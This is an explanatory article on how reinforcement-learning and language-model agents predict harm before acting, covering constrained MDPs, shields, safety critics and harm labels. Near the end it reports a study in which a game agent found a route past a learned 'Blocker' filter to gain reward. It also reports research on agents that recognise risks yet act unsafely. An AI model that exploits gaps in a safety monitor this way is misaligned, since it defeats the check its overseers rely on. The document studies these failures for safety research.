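# Lookahead and learned harm prediction in agent decision-making

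## What does it mean for an agent to check consequences before it acts?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Lookahead means estimating an action's effects before the agent takes it. Harm prediction means estimating only whether those effects will include damage. Engineers combine the two so that an agent can drop an action whose predicted harm is too great. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour from numerical feedback. The same ideas apply to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands and calling software tools.

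### Habit and lookahead

A robot that delivers parcels across a town is always in some *state*, which includes its position, speed, battery charge, and whether the paving is wet. It takes an *action*, such as braking or turning left, and the world moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action based on what it observes. Its *reward* is a number that records task success, such as one point for every parcel that arrives on time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over all possible random outcomes.

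The robot could also take a shortcut along the edge of a canal, which saves ten minutes. On average, once in a thousand trips, the robot slides off the edge and sinks, and nobody gets it back.

A robot that learns purely by trial and error (model-free learning) repeats whatever has been rewarded. Two hundred quick trips along the canal will give it a firm habit of going that way, and there is an 82% chance that it will not have fallen in on any of them. It can learn of the danger from experience only by falling in. Conventional algorithms assume that an agent can get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails in many applications, because an agent cannot recover on its own from a catastrophic action. A *catastrophe* here is a harm that is severe, irreversible and usually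 rare.

The alternative is to simulate first. A *dynamics model* predicts what state follows from a given state and action. For example, it might predict that a left turn on wet stone at this speed ends thirty centimetres nearer the water. The robot feeds each predicted state back into the model along with the next action to produce a *rollout*, one simulated sequence of actions and outcomes. The *horizon*, the number of steps in the rollout, matters because a rollout that ends five steps before the slippery bend cannot include a fall there. Researchers call a learned dynamics model a *world model* when it works from rich input such as camera images. It usually compresses each image into a short internal description, the *latent state*, and makes its predictions in that form.

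The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the difference a model makes as reversible access. Inside a model, a robot can return to the same starting point and try another action as often as its computer allows, whereas it can't undo a step in the real world. Murphy argues for models more on the basis of cost, because model-free methods may need a very large number of interactions to find a good policy, and real interactions cost money. In practice the two styles mix, and an agent often acts on an unfinished model, then improves it with the data it collects.

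### Prediction and judgement

To check consequences before acting, an agent has to predict what will happen, and something has to judge whether that outcome is harmful. Either step can fail even when the other works. The robot might predict in detail that it will fall into the canal but score that outcome as harmless, because no one assigned a penalty to falling into water. Or its designers might have listed every harm correctly while the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the tyres will grip. The robot drives on in both cases, but more data about wet stone would fix only the second failure.

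Some learned components combine the two links and estimate harm directly from the present state or action. A safety critic, for example, estimates the total future harm from following a policy. A *harm predictor* is any learned component that estimates whether a state or action will lead to harm.

A language-model agent's judgement of risk can depend heavily on how the question is put. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built 328 test cases from runs in which an agent had done something risky with emulated software tools. They tested nine models, released between 2023 and early 2025, on each case. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when given a short abstract description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They recognised it 78.2% of the time on average when given the full record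 of the same run. They behaved safely in only 13.3% of cases when placed in the run just before the risky step and told to carry on.

The fall from 98% to 78% has little to do with forecasting, since the full record already contained the actions and their consequences. The models failed to pick out the danger from the detail. These figures need some care because every case was risky, so a model that answered "risky" to everything would have scored 100% on the recognition tests. The abstract descriptions had also stripped away most of the distractions. The last figure also partly reflects selection, since the cases came from runs that had gone wrong. Still, the gap between 78% and 13% is large, and it suggests that an agent needs something neither link supplies, which is a way for a correct verdict to change or stop the action.

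### Where the check sits

Designers can build the check into the training objective, so that the agent is penalised for harm while it learns. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of doing this: shaping the reward so that unsafe actions score badly, and adding a separate cost function. The finished policy then needs no extra computation when it runs, but it can still lapse into unsafe behaviour. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) discusses a method that randomly cuts training episodes short when a robot breaks a constraint. The method's guarantees apply to the overall distribution of behaviour and do not ensure that the deployed robot satisfies the constraint in every state.

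A planner checks consequences at the moment of decision. It uses a model to simulate several routes from the robot's current position, rejects those with too much predicted harm, and picks the best of the rest. This lets it account for current conditions, such as tonight's rain, but takes computing time at every step. It also relies heavily on the model's accuracy. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), inaccuracies in a learned model are particularly harmful inside an optimisation process. This is because a search through ten thousand routes for the best predicted score tends to select a route whose score the model overestimates.

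The check can also be a gate between the agent and the world. The agent proposes one action, and the gate allows, blocks or replaces it. Shields, which control engineers call safety filters, work this way. A gate can guard any policy, but the gate needs a safe alternative to fall back on.

The same learned model can be used in more than one of these places. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a world model that some variants of their agent used to plan again at every step. This planning was slow, so for tasks that need quick reactions they made another variant that uses the world model only during training, in imagined rollouts of 15 steps, and then acts directly from its policy.

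Evidence that a check works in one part of an agent does not show that checks in other parts work. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, reviewed safety methods for robot arms that carry out long sequences of manipulations, and sorted the methods by whether they act on the plan, on the policy or during execution. They note that a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact between gripper and object, and that a constrained policy does not ensure that a monitor will intervene at the right time.

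### The constrained Markov decision process

To check consequences before it acts, an agent needs a specification of how much harm is too much. The standard way to write one is as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The constrained version adds a *cost*, which is a number that records harm, and a *cost limit*.

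Write R for the total reward in one episode (one complete run of the task) and C for the total cost. If the agent receives reward r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, and incurs cost c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, then R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … and C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …. The problem is:

choose the policy π that maximises E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d.

E[ ] is the expected value when the agent follows π, and d is the harm limit. The goal is to find the policy that does the task best among those whose average harm per episode is at most d. Many authors also discount later steps, so that harm far in the future counts less than harm now.

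Subtracting harm from the reward gives an agent one number to maximise, but someone has to choose how much weight to give the harm. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below a set height. An ordinary algorithm with a penalty for violations did about as well as their constrained method, provided the penalty had the right weight. That weight depended heavily on the task, and the researchers saw no clear way to find it in advance. In a drone task, larger penalties made training unstable.

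Lagrangian methods, a common family of algorithms, adjust the weight automatically. The designer sets a limit d on average harm, and the algorithm maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where R is reward and C is harm. It raises the weight λ as long as the measured average harm exceeds d.

For an agent that plans or trains inside a learned world model, Huang and colleagues write the same problem with that model in place of the real transition probabilities. The constraint then bounds the average cost in the model. Whether it also bounds the average cost in the real environment depends on how accurately the model predicts harm.

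### Three ways to limit harm

Expected cost is only one of the quantities a designer can limit, and limiting it protects poorly against rare disasters. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit.

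A designer can instead require that the probability of entering any unsafe state during the episode stay at or below some small δ. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a related rule that caps the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold. Such a rule does not account for severity, because an episode whose total cost is just over the threshold counts the same as one whose cost is a thousand times the threshold.

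The remaining option is to limit the average cost in the worst few percent of episodes. Statisticians call this average conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the costliest share α of episodes, CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1, where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 100. Tetteh and Fleming write α = 0.1 for this worst tenth, while *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) would write α = 0.9.

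We can apply the three to the canal, where losing the robot has a cost of 1, any other trip has a cost of 0, and the designer sets every limit at 0.01.

| What the designer limits | Value for one trip by the shortcut | Within a limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.001 | Yes |
| Probability of failure | 0.001 | Yes |
| Average cost in the worst 1% of cases | 0.1 | No, ten times over |

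The last value is the average over the worst 1% of trips. Out of 1,000 trips, that is ten. One ends in the canal and nine are uneventful, so the average is 1/10.

Expected cost equals the probability of failure here only because the cost is either 0 or 1 and the trip can go wrong only once. In general, the two differ. If a policy enters a forbidden zone in one episode out of 200 but then stays there for 100 steps, its probability of failure is 0.005, while its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, since every failed episode adds at least one to the count. A limit on the count therefore also limits the probability, though it may rule out policies that the probability limit would allow. Mestres and colleagues relied on this relation in their experiments. When they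 constrained the failure probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse, so they used a cumulative cost designed to imply the probability limit.

Averages and tails also differ in simulation experiments. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In the policies they report, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of those policies were unsafe even on average, but Constrained Policy Optimization, on the easiest comparison task, had an average cost of 19, within the limit, and a worst-tenth average of 139. With stricter constraints on a navigation course dense with hazards, reward collapsed before the tail came within the limit. On two simulated running and hopping tasks, several methods brought the tail within the limit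 and kept the reward. A tail limit seems attainable when episodes that are both safe and successful are already common.

A tail limit also doesn't rule out very rare losses. For a loss that either happens or does not, the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is the probability of the loss multiplied by 100, up to a maximum of 1. If the danger on the canal falls to 1 in 100,000, the average falls to 0.001, which is within the limit.

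None of the three values accounts for repetition. If the robot plans 1,000 trips by the shortcut and the risks are independent, the chance that it survives them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of losing the robot, even though each trip met two of the three limits. A designer who wanted to keep the lifetime risk at or below 0.01 could allow at most ten trips. Könighofer and colleagues state that an event with a very low probability at any one time will happen given enough time. They therefore often define a probabilistic guarantee over a fixed span, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

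An agent could refuse to gamble at all. The strictest of the seven kinds of constraint that Wachi and colleagues review require cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. An agent under these constraints could not take the canal path, however much time it saved. Könighofer and colleagues doubt that such guarantees are always realistic. A delivery drone, for instance, may be unable to rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically.

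The table assumes that the chance of harm is known to be 1 in 1,000, but a real robot would have to estimate it. After 200 uneventful trips, a harm predictor might estimate the chance at zero, and every one of these limits would then allow the shortcut.

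## How does a shield block an unsafe action?

A classical shield does not need data on past harm to block an unsafe action. Engineers specify what must never happen and how the world can behave, and a program uses that description to work out which actions could lead to harm. The shield then blocks those actions, however little the agent has learned. For example, it can keep a robot from falling into a canal even if the robot has made 200 trips along it and never fallen in.

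### Building a classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method for reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to keep the heating bill down. Nobody knows exactly how the bill depends on the water level, so the agent has to find out by trial and error.

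The designer first writes the safety rule. For a tank with a valve, the rule is that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

The next step is to build a simplified model of the parts of the world that matter for safety. In this model, between 0 and 1 litres flow out of the tank each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. The model leaves out heating. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank could do, even if it also includes some things the tank never does.

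The program then computes the states from which the agent can always stay safe. Könighofer and colleagues describe this as a game in which the environment tries to cause a violation. The program first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a dangerous state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states are called the winning region. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model.

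An open valve can add up to 2 litres a second to the tank and has to stay open for three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres, nothing overflows in the first two seconds, but by then the agent has no permitted way to rule out an overflow in the third. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 94 litres or more. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing the valve at 3 litres or less and forces an open valve to close once the level reaches 98. It leaves all other choices to the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before a sensor could detect a fall.

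### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose, then replaces the action if it is unsafe. If the valve has been closed for a while and the tank holds 96 litres, a pre-shield allows only "keep it closed". With a post-shield, the agent can pick "open", but the shield replaces that action and the valve stays closed.

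Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as input, and several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shields work with almost any agent, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that a careless implementation can disrupt learning. The algorithm has to credit the reward to the action that the shield carried out. Otherwise, when the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve at 96 litres, the agent would credit the safe action's reward to opening the valve.

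In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivers a package while a second drone flies nearby. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed during training, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. The task suits shielding unusually well because the hard part was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled.

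### Shields that allow some risk

A classical shield assumes the worst case, so it may classify every action as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a probabilistic model instead. Its shield blocks an action if the lowest probability of failure attainable after that action exceeds a threshold.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition. For a state s, an action a and a horizon of h steps,

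risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each. m(s′, h − 1) is the probability of failure within the remaining h − 1 steps if the agent acts as safely as it can from s′ onward. In any failure state, m is 1.

Suppose that the parcel robot reaches the slippery bend and has three actions. The numbers here are invented, and the threshold is 0.02.

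| Action | Chance of falling in at once | Lowest later risk if it does not | Total risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496 | No |
| Brake | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 0.015 | Yes |
| Turn inland | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Yes |

The agent may choose between braking and turning inland, and it will brake if it is short of time. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield would allow all three actions.

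With a threshold of 0.001, the shield would allow no actions, so the designer needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky action in such a state, which here means turning inland. Könighofer and colleagues also suggest a fixed emergency action such as braking or landing. An agent can end up in such a state through bad luck even if the shield approved every earlier step. For example, an action with a 1% chance of leading to a state with a 50% risk of failure adds only 0.005 to the total risk, so a shield with a threshold well above that can still approve it.

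These computations are feasible because the safety model can leave out much of the detail. For the arcade game PAC-MAN, it must include the maze and the ghosts but can omit the dots that the player collects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), an earlier version of the work, reports about 10¹² states in the safety model and 10⁵⁰ in the full game. Jansen and colleagues report that learning took orders of magnitude fewer episodes with the shield.

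A low threshold can make a shield overcautious. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to fly around buildings in a simulated wind, with a horizon of 20 steps. With a threshold of zero, the drone took the longest way round and ended with a lower reward. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings and kept a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and got a higher reward than it did with no shield or a threshold of zero. A designer would have to decide whether these gains were worth the occasional crash.

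### What the guarantee depends on

A shield with an absolute guarantee keeps the agent out of unsafe states during and after training, whatever policy the agent follows, provided that it starts in the winning region and the world behaves as the model allows. Engineers can therefore use such a shield with a neural network they do not understand.

A threshold shield ensures at each step that the agent *could* continue with an acceptably low risk, but it doesn't limit the total risk the agent actually takes. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four steps. At each step the agent can take a safe action or a gamble that fails 10% of the time, and the designer wants a total failure probability of at most 10%. The shield allows the gamble at every step because the agent could take only safe actions from then on. An agent that gambles all four times fails with probability 1 −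 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield could keep track of the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. It could also forbid the gamble outright, but in many environments that rule would forbid everything.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ProbShield, a shield that strictly guarantees that total risk stays within a permitted limit during both learning and use. It does this by dividing the permitted risk among the possible next states. Like the classical shield, it needs a correct model.

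These guarantees hold only for the model that the designer used. If the model of the canal path includes wet stone but not ice, then when the path freezes, the shield still computes a risk of 0.015 for braking, and the robot slides into the canal. Errors in perception have the same effect. The shield has to translate sensor readings into a state of the model, so if a camera system mistakes ice for wet stone, the shield looks up the wrong risk. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

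Writing the model also takes work. Pranger and Könighofer say shielding has seen limited use partly because it demands expertise in formal modelling, which many reinforcement learning practitioners lack. Their software generates models automatically, but only for a family of simple grid worlds, so somebody still has to write the model for a street or a hospital.

### Learning the probabilities while acting

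Several recent designs replace some of the designer's knowledge with data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the designer must still list which states can follow each action, but the agent learns the probabilities as it acts. The program counts how often each outcome occurs and uses the counts to estimate a range for its probability. If the estimated chance of failure lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it. The ranges narrow as data accumulates, and the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

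The robust version may block a harmless action because the agent has never tried it, which then prevents the agent from ever trying it. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick any action at random. This helped it find better routes in two of the five test environments, but it would be a poor idea where a random action could cause serious harm.

All five environments were small simulations with between 202 and 2,000 states, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times with a threshold of 5%. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. Its final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. In another, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. The adaptive shield cut the failure rate there from 99.2% to about 4%, close to the 4.5%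 for a shield given the true probabilities. It also reduced the reward from 30.4 to 8.3, while the agent earned 19.9 under the shield with the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the threshold. The shield relied mostly on its fallback in that task, and familiar routes looked safer than unexplored ones only because the agent had more data on them.

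The gravity task also shows how much depends on the horizon:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Episodes that end in failure | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

Choosing between the two roads, an agent whose shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer still took the dangerous one and failed 40.1% of the time, as it did without a shield.

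This design has no guarantee during early learning, when the probabilities are guesses and one action in twenty bypasses the shield. Later, the default method of forming ranges still has no statistical guarantee. The researchers also tested a method that gives at least a 90% probability that every range contains its true value, but it needs more data and sometimes never became precise enough to be useful.

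### Spending a risk budget

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces ProSh, a method that needs no model of the environment. Instead, it learns a safety critic that estimates the lowest total future cost after each action. The agent starts with a budget equal to the cost limit. At each step, the agent proposes a set of actions, each with a probability and a share of the budget, and the shield checks whether the average share fits the remaining budget.

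If the agent's proposed action would exceed the remaining safety budget on average, the shield chooses randomly between that action and the one the critic rates safest. Suppose 5 units of budget remain, the proposed action would use 8 on average, and the safest action would use 2. Ignoring discounting, the shield takes each action with probability one half, since half of 8 plus half of 2 is 5. After the step, the shield raises the budget if the new state is more dangerous than expected and lowers it if the state is safer, so that the budget stays correct on average.

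Mixing is less restrictive than blocking. If taking a risky action every time would break the limit, a classical shield forbids it, while ProSh can allow it half the time. But the limit then holds only on average across episodes, so the worst episodes can still exceed it.

The guarantee also depends on how accurate the critic is. The researchers prove that

expected cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

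where Δ is the critic's largest error on any state and action, and γ is the discount factor, the weight that each later step has relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99 and Δ is 0.1, the extra term is 20. That is twice the cost limit of 10 in most of the experiments. And because Δ is the *largest* error, one badly misjudged state is enough to spoil the bound, even if the agent has never been there. A rare catastrophe is a likely place for such an error.

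In practice, ProSh did much better than the bound suggests. On six simulated robot tasks, it kept average cost within the limit for almost all of training, while four of the five comparison methods often exceeded it. The fifth, PPO-Saute, was also safe, but it earned very little reward on the two tasks where a robot must reach a goal among hazards. With three runs per method, these experiments provide little evidence about rare failures.

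### Keeping a way back

A recovery-based shield allows an action only if a backup policy could bring the agent to safety afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes the designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region of states that this controller never leaves. The agent learns the dynamics from data with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to every prediction.

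Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by a fixed number of steps under the backup controller. The margins of error form a region around each predicted state. If every region is within the safety limits and the last is also inside the controller's home region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over for that step.

This design limits accumulated risk by giving each step a small risk allowance. The allowances add up to the limit on total risk, so with 0.0001 per step and 1,000 steps, the total risk is at most 10%.

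By the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations on any of ten tasks. The loss in performance varied a lot between tasks. When balancing a pole on a cart moving at a target speed, the shielded agent scored 30.7, while an unshielded method that stayed safe 98% of the time scored 152. On a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot's score exactly equaled the maximum bonus for staying upright, so it apparently never moved forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small region they could verify for it.

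The guarantee applies only once the learned model's margins of error are accurate, and the agents did break the safety rules early in training. The proof also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve closely enough to ignore any skew or heavy tails. The researchers found that this broadly held in most of their environments. The assumption is demanding for a shield that allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, because such rare events lie in the tail of the curve, where there is the least data.

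*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a later method in which the agent also learns the backup policy, by training it purely to avoid failure. In one of the method's three modes, the designer supplies the true transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step. In this mode, the method earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and both met their safety targets to within sampling error.

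In the second mode, the agent estimates the probabilities by counting. The guarantee then holds with high probability, but only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times, including actions that drive the robot into the canal. The required number of tries for each action in each state grows with (H/ε)² × S, where H is the horizon, ε is the tolerated error and S is the number of states. For a horizon of 20 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this is 400 million tries, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

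The third mode uses no model and learns the risk of each action directly from experience. Its guarantee holds only after learning has converged. In small simulated environments, the two modes that learn usually reached the required safety level in the last 100 episodes of training, and most of the failures to reach it were in the larger ones. The agents learned what to avoid by having accidents earlier in training.

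## How does an agent learn to predict harm?

When nobody can write the model that a classical shield needs, a harm predictor can instead learn from recorded states and actions labeled as harmful or harmless. For rare catastrophes, harmful examples are scarce.

### Cost models and safety critics

A *cost model* estimates the cost of a single state or action. For example, it might output the probability that a camera image shows a robot in the water. A safety critic estimates the total future cost of taking an action and then following a given policy.

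An agent needs the second kind of estimate because a state can be harmless in itself even when harm can no longer be avoided, as with the water tank whose valve opens at 95 litres. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, one metre from a wall. A cost model that had learned only what collisions look like would rate that car as safe.

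Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, point out that ordinary classification can fit the label for one moment but not the chance of failure later on. They train the critic with a recursive formula called a Bellman equation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same equation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate for action a in state s. The label c is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, the policy's action there is a′, and γ is the discount factor. The estimate is 1 if the agent has already failed, and otherwise the discounted average of the estimates one step later. If γ is 1 and episodes end at the first failure, Q is the probability of ever failing.

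Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parcel robot skids on 20% of its trips round the canal bend. Half of all skids carry it to the edge, and it always falls in from there. All other trips end safely. γ is 0.9, and the critic's estimates start at zero everywhere except in the water, where the label is 1. Each round of training recalculates every estimate from the previous round's values.

| Training round | At the edge | Skidding | Entering the bend |
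|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.405 ≈ 0.073 |

The warning moves back one step per round and weakens as it goes. The true chance of falling in from the bend is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but the critic settles at 0.073, so a shield that blocked anything above 0.08 would let the robot into the bend. Setting γ to 1 would prevent this weakening, but Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount to limit how far back a failure signal travels.

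The estimate also depends on what the agent does next. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random, so accidents often follow even cautious steps, and a critic that learns from all the data becomes too pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained their critic on a policy that already avoided the actions the critic rated too risky. *FAITH* (2026), like ProSh, instead estimates the harm that remains under the safest possible behaviour. It describes its critic's outputs as practical estimates, not formal certificates, because discounting and approximation errors can both shift them.

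Many systems use both kinds of predictor. In *OSIL* (2026), a critic learns to estimate long-term costs from the outputs of a learned cost model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in safety filters that operate on a world model's latent state. A classifier learns to recognise failures from labelled observations, and a critic learns from the classifier whether the agent can still avoid them. The critic therefore also misses any harm that the classifier fails to recognise.

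### Where the labels come from

Labels can come from failures that have already occurred. Srinivasan and colleagues let their agents fail in a practice environment, such as a simulator, before moving them to the real task. Thananjeyan and colleagues started from a set of recorded violations, some of which a person can stage under controlled conditions. Their agent hands control to a recovery policy whenever the critic's estimate passes a threshold. Their method traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and about three times more efficiently on a physical robot. Both groups used yes-or-no labels, which are easy to supply because people can easily see failures such as a robot falling over.

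People can also judge behaviour directly. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) replaces expert-designed costs with people's labels of whether a stretch of behaviour was safe. Human judgements are expensive, so experiments often simulate them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a program with access to the true costs answered up to 20,000 queries in place of a person. Such an experiment can show that a predictor learns from consistent judgements, but not how well it handles the inconsistent ones a tired person might give.

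The third source is a written rule. Xue, Yuan and colleagues designed PROCO for records that contain almost no failures (*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, 2026). Such records are common because a supervisor will stop a robot that is about to hit something. The last state before the intervention looks safe in the data, even though the robot would have crashed a moment later.

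PROCO gives a language model a description of the task and its safety rule, and asks it to write a cost function somewhat stricter than the rule. A program checks that the function flags every one of up to 100 known unsafe examples and an acceptable share of the safe data. If the function fails, the language model tries again. To generate the failures that the records lack, PROCO then runs short rollouts in a learned dynamics model and keeps those that reach a flagged state. It trains a critic on these rollouts.

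Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 simulated tasks. An existing method called FISOR, trained on safe data alone, met the safety threshold on none, and its average penalty for unsafe behavior was 10.7 times the threshold. With PROCO, it met the threshold on 15 tasks, and the average penalty fell to 0.6 times the threshold. Its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the best result in the data, so the agent was safer in large part because it did less. Longer rollouts made the agent less safe on navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn.

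### Harm that nobody labelled

A rule covers only the harms its writer thought of, and a record of failures is limited to what has already gone wrong. A human judge can recognise a new kind of harm, but only if it comes up while the judge is watching.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase in its way. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the objective still won't account for damage to anything else in the room. The labels used to train a harm predictor have the same weakness. If the parcel robot's labels cover only falls into the canal, its harm predictor will output zero for a turn that pushes a cyclist off the path, even if the robot forecasts the turn's effects accurately.

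*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) showed in a small physical experiment that a learned safety filter can miss a harm it has no label for. A robot arm swept objects across a table, and the researchers trained three filters, each with labels for a different forbidden region. They then chose a new region between two of the old ones and replayed a sweep that carried objects through it. None of the three filters flagged it. The researchers' own filter flagged the new region when given a picture of the outcome to avoid. Both kinds of filter used a world model's predictions, so the first three missed the new region because they had no label for it. The picture method still needs somebody to think of the harm, and it works only for images like those in the world model's training data.

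### Learning from a person who intervenes

An early attempt to learn to predict harm from human judgement shows that much can go wrong even when the harm is simple. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play an Atari video game and blocked every catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it took over from the person for the rest of training.

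They chose three games and defined a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The agent could avoid all of these by changing its action at the last moment, so the Blocker needed to judge only the current state and action, as a cost model does. The researchers set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

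The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Pong, it did so even with an agent that the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker probably failed to stop this because the position looked unlike anything in its training data. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

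The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The improvement suggests that label quality deserves at least as much attention as network design.

Saunders and colleagues also tried removing the Blocker and giving the agent a large penalty for each catastrophe. The agent never stopped causing them. In Pong, even after the agent mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept swinging between about 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. The likely cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids catastrophes stops collecting examples of them, and its estimate of how bad they are drifts. When the researchers switched off learning, attempted catastrophes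 fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing actions at random. Removing the randomness alone did not help.

Competent agents make the labelling slower too. The researchers estimate the human time as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

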